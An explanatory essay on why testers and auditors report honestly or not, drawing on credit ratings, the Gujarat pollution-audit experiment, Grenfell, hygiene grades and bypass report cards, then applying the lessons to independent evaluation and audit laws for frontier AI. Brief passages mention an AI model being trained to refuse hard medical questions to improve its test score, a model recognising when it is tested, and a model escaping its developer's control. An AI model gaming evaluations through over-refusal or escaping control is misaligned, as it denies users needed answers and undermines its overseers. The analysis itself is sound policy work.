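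Becker and Milbourn studied the growth of Fitch, a third rating agency, in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. As its share grew, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded. S&P's ratings also predicted defaults less well. Companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when Fitch's share was high.

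Fitch did not enter industries at random, so something else could have caused the decline. Becker and Milbourn checked several possibilities and found that Fitch's growth was unrelated to the growth of borrowing in an industry. Ordinary accounting figures also predicted defaults just as well where Fitch was strong, so defaults had not become harder to predict. Becker and Milbourn suggest that sharing the market left the older agencies with less future profit to protect, which fits the formula above.

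In the card-grading market, by contrast, the new entrants were at least as strict as the original grader. One likely reason is that a bond may take years to default, while a dealer can check a card's grade on the spot, so the new graders could quickly show buyers that they were better.

Vehicle emissions tests are an even harder case, because drivers want to pass whether or not the result is accurate, and other people breathe most of the pollution. Thomas Hubbard found in a 2002 study of California's testing market that drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a station that had passed them than to one that had failed them.

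Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at more than 11,000 stations in New York State. Stations with more local competitors passed cars at considerably higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Limits on the price of a test may have made this worse by leaving stations with fewer legal ways to compete. Competitors' locations were not random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide. But it illustrates a limit of reputation, which encourages honesty only when the people who choose the tester want the truth. A station can have an excellent reputation among drivers because it passes nearly everyone.

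### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that changing auditors' incentives can make them more honest comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases.

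The system had several safeguards on paper. The state regulator had to recertify audit teams every two years, auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification, and no audit firm could work for the same plant more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. So some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

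Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system in 2009 and 2010. The experiment covered all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose about half for the new system, which made four changes.

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
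3. Engineering colleges made unannounced backchecks of a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

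The control plants still hired and paid their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges backchecked some of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

In the control group, auditors falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant with the legal limits. For soot and other airborne particles, they reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit, while backchecks found that 59 percent did. Auditors placed 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with only 19 percent in the backchecks. A false reading in that range was safe to report because it was legal and did not look suspiciously good.

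The treatment cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked for both treatment and control plants at the same time reported higher pollution at the treatment plants, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. Some false reporting remained. Treatment auditors still put 39 percent of plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the backchecks.

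About six months after the last audits, treatment plants also polluted less than control plants, by 0.21 standard deviations. Part of that difference came from a few control plants with extremely high readings, and capping those readings reduces it to 0.14 or 0.11, depending on the cap. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits did not rise significantly, because the cuts came mainly from plants far above the limits.

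Adding government inspections seems to have achieved less. In preliminary results from a second report on the project, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), pollution did not fall significantly at plants where inspections roughly doubled, from two to four a year.

### Why the experiment cannot say which change worked

Every treatment plant got all four changes, so the comparison with control plants measures only their combined effect. Testing every combination of the changes would have taken 16 groups of about 30 plants each, and the researchers judged their sample too small to measure each change's effect separately.

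They also expected each change to depend on the others. If a central pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses the auditor, it can pick the most lenient one. If plants can't choose but nobody checks the readings, auditors can collect the higher fee and invent numbers as before, or take a bribe. Backchecks do little if a lenient auditor still gets more business. A change that seems useless by itself might therefore be essential to the package.

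The bonus began a year later, which gives some clues about its effect. Reported pollution at treatment plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, but control plants showed no such jump. This suggests that paying for accuracy helped, but the timing of the bonus was not random, and auditors also received new assignments at the start of the second year.

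The evidence that backchecks mattered by themselves is weaker. Auditors in the control group reported more accurately after one of their plants had received a backcheck, perhaps because they realized it could happen again. Higher pay alone is unlikely to explain the results, because a firm that worked in both groups had the extra money whichever plant it was auditing but reported more honestly only about the treatment plants.

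Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate benefits of $7,300 per plant and costs of $1,300. The result might fade if auditors or plants learned to bribe the backcheckers, and two years may have been too short for that to happen.

### Grenfell Tower

On June 14, 2017, a fire at Grenfell Tower, a London apartment block, killed 72 people. It spread over the outside through combustible cladding and insulation that the owner had added in a recent renovation. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, blamed the makers of these products for systematic dishonesty. It also found serious failures by the organizations that tested the products, certified them, and supervised the certifiers.

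Celotex, which made most of the insulation, had it tested in 2014 at the Building Research Establishment, a former government laboratory. The test wall included fire-resistant boards in critical positions, which helped it pass. The laboratory's report did not mention the boards, so anyone who read it would have thought that the insulation had passed without them. The Inquiry found that the laboratory had been complicit in Celotex's strategy to mislead buyers.

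The cladding panels had a certificate from the British Board of Agrément, a commercial certifier. Their maker, Arconic, had withheld test results showing that the panels burned dangerously when installed in one of their two forms. The Inquiry concluded that such deception succeeded largely because the certifier was incompetent, and that the certifier had not managed the conflict between attracting customers and examining their products rigorously. UKAS, the national accreditation body, was supposed to check the certifiers but relied too much on their candor.

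Under the Gujarat reforms, a certifier assigned to Arconic and paid a fixed fee would have had less reason to please the company, but would not have been more competent or known about the missing tests. The Inquiry recommended that manufacturers give a new construction regulator the full testing history of each product, and that certificates include all the test results that support them. Manufacturers could then no longer show certifiers only their best results.

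### Changing how testers get paid and chosen

A first step is to make the fee independent of the result. In 2008 the three main rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, to charge issuers before rating their securities. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still collect several ratings and publish the best. Automatically publishing every rating an issuer requests would prevent that, unless issuers first ask the agencies informally what rating they would give.

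However, a rater who has already been paid has less reason to work hard. Bolton and colleagues warn that up-front fees could lead agencies to invest too little in accuracy. Gujarat dealt with this problem through backchecks and bonuses, which were possible because a second team could measure the same chimney a few days later. Paying for accuracy is much harder when it may take years to learn whether a result was right.

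Random assignment goes further than a fixed fee by taking the choice of auditor away from the firm. But it also prevents good auditors from winning more clients, which matters because even in Gujarat there was some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. An assigned auditor may also know little about the firm at first. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than one year in fields such as financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive.

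Rotation limits how much an auditor can earn from any one client. An auditor who makes $20,000 a year from a client has $400,000 at stake if the relationship could last 20 years, but only $60,000 if it must end after three. However, the auditor may still want to be known as lenient to attract other clients. Gujarat's three-year limit was in force the whole time auditors there were inventing readings, so rotation was not enough.

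Liability makes lying more expensive. In the example with defects that seldom come to light, the rater would gain $600,000 by lying and face a 0.9 percent chance of exposure. It would stay honest only if exposure cost it at least $67 million, which is $57 million more than the future profit it already risks. A small testing firm couldn't pay that much. Courts may also have trouble telling a dishonest report from an honest mistake, and a tester who fears being sued for mistakes may reject sound products or qualify every statement until the report is useless. In the United States, rating agencies won most of the cases against them before the crisis, partly by arguing that ratings are free speech.

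### Auditing the auditors

After the accounting scandals of 2001 and 2002, the United States still let companies choose and pay their own financial auditors, but it put the auditors under supervision. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects a selection of audits and can punish audit firms. The act also restricted the other services that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favor of requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt this requirement.

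In 2024, PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had approved accounts without enough evidence in 39 percent of the audits they reviewed, down from 46 percent in 2023. At the four largest audit firms, the rate fell from 26 percent to 20 percent. The accounts themselves may still have been correct. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. After two decades of inspections, auditors still often fail to gather enough evidence, though these figures cannot show how much worse audits would be without inspections.

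Supervision can fail in the same way as audits. UKAS relied on what certifiers told it, while the backcheckers in Gujarat took their own readings. A supervisor that only reads an auditor's files can find missing work but may not notice invented measurements.

### Evaluators of AI models

An AI evaluator may depend on the developer for its fee, for access to the model, and for permission to publish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluations of AI typically happen when a developer volunteers for one or commissions and pays for it. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with privileges similar to employees'. Disagreements over what the evaluators may publish have already begun.

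AI evaluation mostly lacks the conditions that make reputation work. There are only a few frontier developers, so each is a large client. An evaluator that earns equal income from five of them risks a fifth of that income by offending one. Dangerous behavior in an AI model may also be rare or hard to trace, so a lenient report is unlikely to come to light.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund, paid for by AI companies, with an independent administrator that would select, assign and pay the evaluators. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating evaluations, and neither the companies nor the original evaluators could veto its use. Evaluators could not sell advice to the companies they examine. This would copy much of the Gujarat package. (Kalkar and Chowdhury both work for organizations in the field of AI evaluation, which could benefit from such a fund.)

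The PCAOB, one of their models for the fund, is only partly comparable. Public companies must pay fees that fund the PCAOB's supervision of auditors, but they still choose and hire the auditors themselves. Other arrangements leave funders with some power too. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, but the board still needs Meta to add money to the trust.

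A fund would also leave developers in control of access. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who can examine their models and in what form, and researchers who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A Gujarat plant, by contrast, had to admit its assigned auditor, and the backcheckers needed only samples of its wastewater and gases. An AI developer that dislikes an evaluator could give it a less capable version of the model or only a few days to work. Rules on payment therefore need to come with minimum terms for access.

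Honest reports can mislead buyers when the developer controls which ones are published. Suppose four evaluators each have a 30 percent chance of finding a certain defect. There is a 76 percent chance that at least one will find it, but more than a 99 percent chance that at least one will miss it. A developer that can choose which reports to release will therefore almost always have a clean one, and buyers who see it learn very little. As with rating shopping, the remedy is to require the developer to disclose every evaluation it commissions and to give the evaluator the right to publish its conclusions after removing dangerous details and trade secrets.

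Evaluators who work inside a company may see more, but they may also grow close to the people they are judging. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) discusses rotating them and imposing cooling-off periods before they can move between evaluator and developer. Rotation means new evaluators have to learn the developer's systems, and cooling-off periods make the job less attractive in a field with few experts. The Gujarat results are of limited use here because those auditors spent only about three days a year at each plant. Better incentives made them more honest, but someone who works beside a developer's staff every day may be under pressures that a fixed fee doesn't remove.

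Governments could also do some of the testing themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examined nine auditing regimes in high-risk industries and found that public bodies were more involved where possible harm was severe and uncertain, information was sensitive, and claims were expensive to check. It recommends that public bodies help conduct safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that require access to a model's internal workings, and leave more routine audits to private firms under public oversight. The case studies do not assess how well the auditing works. The paper estimates that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of employees for this work. A public tester may also face political pressure instead of commercial pressure.

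It is difficult to pay evaluators for accuracy, whoever employs them, because nobody has a list of a model's real defects to check their reports against. A second evaluator can repeat the tests on the same version of the model, which would expose invented results. But if both use similar methods, they may miss the same defects and appear accurate because they agree.

Planted defects could encourage evaluators to report what they find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which an employer secretly changes something at random and checks whether the monitor reports it. Kalkar and colleagues similarly suggest hiding proficiency tests in evaluators' routine work. A supervisor of AI evaluators could occasionally give them a model with a known defect, without telling them which model it was, and base part of their pay on whether they reported the defect. Evaluators who wanted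 to please developers would then risk losing pay with every defect they left out. The scheme would work only if evaluators couldn't tell planted defects from natural ones. Otherwise, they might report only the planted ones.

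## What buyers, sellers and authorities do with the results

Even a good test, honestly reported, protects people only if someone acts on the results. Buyers can switch to a better product, the seller can repair the defective one, or an authority can force the seller to repair or withdraw it.

Buyers will switch only if they see the result when they are choosing, understand it, and have something better to switch to. According to Dranove and Jin, the conventional wisdom is that strong reviews in the magazine *Consumer Reports* were critical to Japanese carmakers' success in the United States in the 1970s. Buyers also have to care about the quality that the test measured, and ordinary customers may be satisfied with an AI model even if it would help a criminal build a weapon.

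A seller has to be able to fix the defect, and fixing it has to cost less than leaving it alone. The seller gains from a repair if

C < L + q × F,

where C is the cost of the repair, L is the profit it would otherwise lose as buyers leave, q is the chance that an authority acts, and F is the penalty. If a repair costs $5 million, buyers' departure would cost $1 million, and there is a 10 percent chance of a $20 million fine, the seller will leave the defect in place. At a 25 percent chance, it will make the repair. The seller also must not have a cheaper way to raise its score.

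An authority can use test results to protect even people who have never heard of the test, but it needs the legal power to act, a standard that defines which results are unacceptable, and the staff and will to enforce that standard. In Gujarat, the heaviest polluters cut their emissions after auditors began to report honestly to the regulator. Publishing results can also lead to rules. Dranove and Jin note that a US law of 2000 required disclosure of cars' rollover risks, and that minimum standards followed in 2005.

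### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station showed hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. In response, county inspectors began giving each restaurant a card for its window in January 1998, with an A for a score of 90 or more, a B for the 80s, a C for the 70s, and the numerical score for anything lower. The county had already been inspecting restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the results.

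*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) examines the effect of restaurant hygiene grade cards on inspection scores, revenue and hospital admissions. The average score rose from about 75 to about 90 between 1996 and the end of 1998, but much of the rise came from changes in how inspectors scored. Allowing for those changes, Jin and Leslie estimate that the cards raised scores by 4.4 points where display was mandatory and by 3.3 points in cities where it was voluntary.

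Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Customers began to respond once restaurants had to display the cards. Revenue rose by 5.7 percent at restaurants with an A and 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. The average restaurant took in about $260,000 a year, so an A brought in roughly $13,000 more than a B. If a fifth of that was profit, it would cover $2,600 of extra cleaning and maintenance a year, but not a new kitchen.

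Higher scores did not prove that the kitchens were cleaner, because inspectors may have become reluctant to give a B that would drive customers away. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence, and found that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20 percent.

This became one of the best-known results in the study of disclosure. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grading after it came out, according to Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that officials or commentators cited the illness figure in 61 percent of the adoption debates they identified.

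### The salmonella outbreak

Ho and colleagues at first assumed the figure was right. While planning a trial of hygiene grades in the Seattle area, they found that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fluctuate so much that even a 20 percent fall would be hard to detect. To see why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added the infections that doctors and laboratories must report to the state.

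The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California just before the original study's data began. The main source appears to have been a single large egg ranch. Egg producers introduced testing, vaccination and stricter procedures, and infections fell across the region, including in neighboring Orange County, which did not grade its restaurants.

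| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles County (grades from 1998) | 25.2 | 23.6 | 21.0 | 20.0 | 16.1 | 11.8 |
| Orange County (no grades) | 24.8 | 25.5 | 21.0 | 20.3 | 12.0 | 11.0 |

Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, including the north, which had escaped the outbreak. So the end of the outbreak in Los Angeles looked like an effect of the cards. Ho and colleagues checked this by applying the original method to the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They found an equally large "effect", although none of the counties had changed its grading policy.

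The original method also wrongly assumed that, outside Los Angeles, foodborne illnesses followed the same trend as other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, which it used as a second comparison. Between the years before the cards and the years after, foodborne admissions fell by about 17 percent both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 8 or 9 percent in both. Because the changes were so similar in the two places, the cards can explain almost none of the fall in foodborne admissions.

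Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply published under the same title, report that the fall in Los Angeles is still pronounced compared with central and northern California, but not significant compared with the rest of southern California. They suggest that the Los Angeles cards may have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too.

Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, give good reasons to doubt that the grade cards reduced illness in neighboring counties. The region covers more than 55,000 square miles, and illness there had been falling since 1994. Inspectors also needed months to visit the more than 20,000 restaurants in Los Angeles, so any benefit to other counties should have arrived later and been smaller. But the estimated effects appeared everywhere at the same time and were the same size. And if the cards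 did affect neighboring counties, the original comparison would be unreliable anyway.

So the 20 percent figure is no longer good evidence that grades prevent illness, though grades may still affect health. In an earlier version of their paper, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader acknowledge that the improved methods are too weak to detect even substantial effects. When they compared Los Angeles with the rest of the south over the original five years, the margin of error for the effect of compulsory display ran from about an 18 percent fall in admissions to a 22 percent rise.

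Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so those still stand. But the hospital figures were the main reason to think that the higher scores reflected cleaner kitchens. Without them, nobody can tell how much of the increase in scores came from better hygiene and how much from more generous inspectors. The revenue finding does not have this problem, and it is the best evidence from Los Angeles that displaying inspection results changes what buyers do.

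*Digitizing Disclosure* (2018) reports that when the review site Yelp began to show San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores, customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones. An alert that appeared only for low scorers reduced those intentions by a further 9 percent, though it used the same threshold, so how prominently a site displays a result can matter a good deal. Restaurants with an alert were also less likely to get a second one, which suggests that some improved their hygiene.

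Buyers don't always respond this much. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which nursing-home report cards made patients only slightly more likely to choose higher-rated homes.

### Surgeons who chose healthier patients

A seller can sometimes improve its score without improving its product. In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate after coronary bypass surgery, and in 1992 it added rates for individual surgeons. Pennsylvania published similar report cards from November 1992. Both states adjusted the figures for how ill patients were, but surgeons can see things about a patient that the records leave out, so they could improve their scores by avoiding patients who were sicker than their records showed.

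Suppose the state expects 3 percent of a surgeon's diabetic patients to die. Of 100 such patients, 20 have an unusually severe form of the disease and a 7 percent risk of death, and the other 80 have a 2 percent risk. If the surgeon operates on all of them, an average of three die, as expected. If the surgeon turns away the 20 severe cases, the death rate falls to 2 percent, a third below what the state expects, even though the surgeon operates no better than before.

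Early researchers credited New York's report cards with a fall in deaths after bypass surgery, but their studies counted only patients who had the operation. In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) followed nearly all elderly Americans on Medicare, the public insurance program, who went to hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, whether or not they had surgery. A heart attack is an emergency, so hospitals have little chance to choose these patients. The researchers compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states.

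They judged how ill patients were by what hospitals had spent on them in the year before.

| Change in earlier hospital spending per patient, 1990 to 1994 | New York and Pennsylvania | All other states |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | +0.1% |

The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, the group of patients receiving bypass surgery became healthier. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63 percent of cardiac surgeons said that because of the report cards they accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

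The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass within a year rose by between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points, from a base of 13.1 percent. All of the increase was among healthier patients, who gained little from it. Sicker patients had fewer nonsurgical procedures to open blocked arteries, and both groups waited longer for treatment. The share of sicker patients who returned to hospital with heart failure within a year rose by about 2 percentage points, from a base of 9.4 percent. Hospital spending rose by about 4 percent in the main comparison, but the increase was not statistically significant when the two states were compared only with three of their neighbors.

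When Dranove and colleagues looked only at patients who had the operation, as the earlier studies had, they also found that the death rate fell by about one percentage point. The policy looked like a failure when they counted everyone who might have needed surgery.

The report cards achieved one of their aims, as more of the severely ill patients went to teaching hospitals, which the researchers used as a rough stand-in for high quality. But the researchers conclude that, on balance, the report cards left patients worse off, at least in the short run. Their data cover no more than four years of either program, and the balance could change over a longer period if bad surgeons improve or leave the field.

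One remedy is to score the outcome for everyone who needed help, and Pennsylvania later developed a report card for heart attack patients. Similarly, if a test of an AI model counts only the share of its medical answers that are wrong, the developer can improve the score by training the model to refuse hard questions. The people who ask those questions may need answers most, so a better test would report refusals as well as errors.

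### Buyers who knew which AI to choose

A buyer can also make poor use of an accurate result. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues had 330 people make 30 decisions each. They judged whether a patch of skin showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could answer themselves or hand the question to one of ten simulated AI systems. They earned about 10 cents for every correct answer.

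Good systems were right 90 percent of the time and bad ones 15 percent. Each decision involved a new set of ten systems, of which three, six or nine were bad, depending on the group. Some groups saw only the systems' names, while others saw a label giving each system's accuracy in outside tests. Every good system had a high score, but so did a third of the bad ones, which did well in testing but not in real use.

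The researchers assumed that people answering on their own would be correct about 55 percent of the time. The table shows how often someone who delegated could expect a correct answer.

| Bad systems in the market | Picking at random | Picking only systems with a high score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 10 | 68% | 81% |
| 6 in 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 in 10 | 23% | 34% |

The label mattered most in the middle row, where it made delegating better than answering alone. In the bottom row, delegating was not worthwhile even with the best use of the label.

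Participants with the label chose bad AI systems significantly less often in all three markets. They got about 1.2 more decisions in ten right than participants without it when three in ten systems were bad, and 0.8 more when six in ten were. When nine in ten were bad, the gain was not significant. The label did not change how often people delegated to an AI system, even in the market where six in ten were bad and it should have led most of them to start.

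Another 30 people faced the market with nine bad systems and saw a second label, which showed the quality of each system's training data. Together, the two labels identified the one good system with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people with no labels in the same market. Even so, they delegated only 57.7 percent of their decisions to a system that was right 90 percent of the time. They earned an average of 147 coins less than they would have by always delegating, equivalent to about five correct answers out of 30.

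Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident, wanted to stay in control, or still distrusted AI. The experiment did not test which explanation was right. The group was small and the stakes were low. Prices and systems were fixed, so the experiment does not show how sellers would respond to a label.

The labels did reduce reliance on bad AI systems. That matters more for safety than getting people to use good ones, because someone who relies on a bad system may come to harm, while someone who refuses a good one loses a benefit. The failure to delegate to good systems matters more for developers' incentives, since they have less reason to earn a proven good result if it wins over only some of the customers it should.

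### What AI companies did about adverse findings

When an outsider finds dangerous behavior in an advanced AI model, much depends on what the developer does about it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, Casper, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for public evidence that developers had responded. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations published between March 2023 and August 2026, then narrowed down the findings.

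| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| Distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about a named model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met criteria for significant risk, set in advance | 179 |
| Those with a specific and proportionate company response on public record | 25 |
| Those without one | 154 |

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what might be a safety hazard, so a company can't easily dismiss the findings as concerns it doesn't share. A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. By this standard, 86 percent of the significant findings had no adequate response.

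A company could do a great deal and still not meet this strict standard. It might fix a problem without crediting the evaluator, or keep quiet about a new safeguard so that attackers don't learn how it works. It might have found the same problem in its own tests, or replaced the model before the report came out. The public record would show the same 25 responses whether companies acted on only those 25 findings, or acted on half of the 179 and publicly credited the evaluator in 28 percent of those cases. The study therefore gives a rough lower limit on how often companies responded, but cannot show how often they did nothing.

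Published reports may also be a poor guide to what evaluators tell developers in private. A developer that hears about a problem before release can fix it immediately, and the final report may then describe only the repaired model. But a developer that controls what an evaluator can publish may keep the most embarrassing findings out of the record. These effects work in opposite directions, and readers cannot tell from the public record which is larger.

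*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, expresses doubt that companies' evaluation results much affect their safeguards or their decisions to release a model. This is an opinion rather than a measurement. The Belfer Center figures are consistent with it, but also with companies making repairs without disclosing them.

A repair protects users even if the developer doesn't announce it. But a buyer choosing between models can read about the defect and not about the repair, so the careful developer gets no reward for making it.

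Casper and colleagues found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, but only one case involved binding action. In the earlier formula, q has therefore been close to zero, so developers have had to weigh the cost of a repair mainly against the loss of customers. That loss may be small when the danger falls mostly on people who are not customers.

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance. They conclude that formal procedures for response, repair, verification and follow-up could make developers' responses more consistent. A simple version would give the developer a deadline to say whether it accepts a finding and what it has changed, then let the evaluator test again.

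The second test needs questions that the developer has not seen, but it need not be expensive. If a model gave dangerous answers to 20 of 1,000 requests in the first test and then answers 300 new requests of the same kind without a failure, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate has fallen from about 2 percent to below 1 percent, provided the model did not recognize the test.

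## Audits now required or promised for advanced AI

Outside evaluators have mostly examined frontier AI models at the developer's invitation. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and a bill in the US House of Representatives would go further. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire auditors by the end of 2026. But an audit can range from testing one product to investigating a whole company, and some auditors have to take much more on trust than others.

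### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for comparing audits, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor examines | Reliance on the company's word | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular AI system | Heavy | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Risks across the company as well, with more non-public information | Less | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
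| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Little | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same, closely enough to rule out significant deception | None on any point that matters | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that its filters block requests for help with biological weapons. An AAL-1 auditor might send test requests to the filtered model and trust the company's claim that customers get the same filters. An AAL-2 auditor might also read internal records, interview engineers, and ask whether staff use an unfiltered copy. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the records were complete and that no undisclosed copy was running.

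That last step shows why the top levels of the scale are hard to reach. A company can hand over the logs from its computers, but an auditor who suspects deception also needs to know that the logs are genuine and that the company has no other computers. Brundage and colleagues judge that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organizationally feasible, and they call for research and early trials. One obstacle is that auditors need to see secrets without being able to spread them. The paper suggests showing some material to only a few auditors on the company's premises, or having an AI system summarize what is too sensitive to share, though the summary would then need to be checked too.

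The levels measure only how much confidence an audit deserves, so an audit can reach a high level while covering very few risks. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models and data, and social harms such as addiction to AI, but lawmakers have concentrated on catastrophes.

### Illinois: did the developer keep its promises?

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. The act takes effect in January 2027, but according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), its audit requirement does not begin until January 1, 2028. California and New York have similar safety laws, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither requires an independent audit.

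Under the Illinois law, each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", a document setting out how it will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The framework must cover cybersecurity, internal governance, and risks from models that the company uses only internally, among other subjects, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that an independent auditor checks each year whether the developer has complied with the framework requirements. The law also has rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest, and publication of the results. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Carahsoft puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

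Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their procedures work as intended. The audit can catch a company that ignores its own procedures, but it is less useful when the company follows procedures that are too weak. If a developer promises in its framework to run 200 tests for dangerous answers before each release, an auditor can confirm that it ran all 200 and found no failures, though so few tests will usually miss a rare failure.

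Compliance audits also give developers a reason to promise little, because a detailed promise is easier to break than a vague one. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this, since critics can compare them and point out which companies have promised least.

### The European code: outside tests, with exceptions

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, focuses more on the model itself. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They can skip the outside tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer. They can also do so if they looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

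A developer that searches for an evaluator and finds none is exempt, so the commitment is limited by the supply of evaluators. Signing the code is voluntary, but the code gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate models itself and require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

### The FRONTIER Act: licensed verifiers

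Representative Jay Obernolte's proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. The terms described here come from the text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, which Congress could change.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. This organization would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, which a compliance audit does not cover.

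To be adequate, the safeguards must ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and if the model contributes in certain ways, such as by helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control. A model that would bring $20 billion in benefits but might cause a $10 trillion disaster would meet the standard if the chance of disaster was below 0.2 percent. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1 percent chance of such an event from a 0.4 percent chance, so the verifier's conclusion would depend heavily on judgment.

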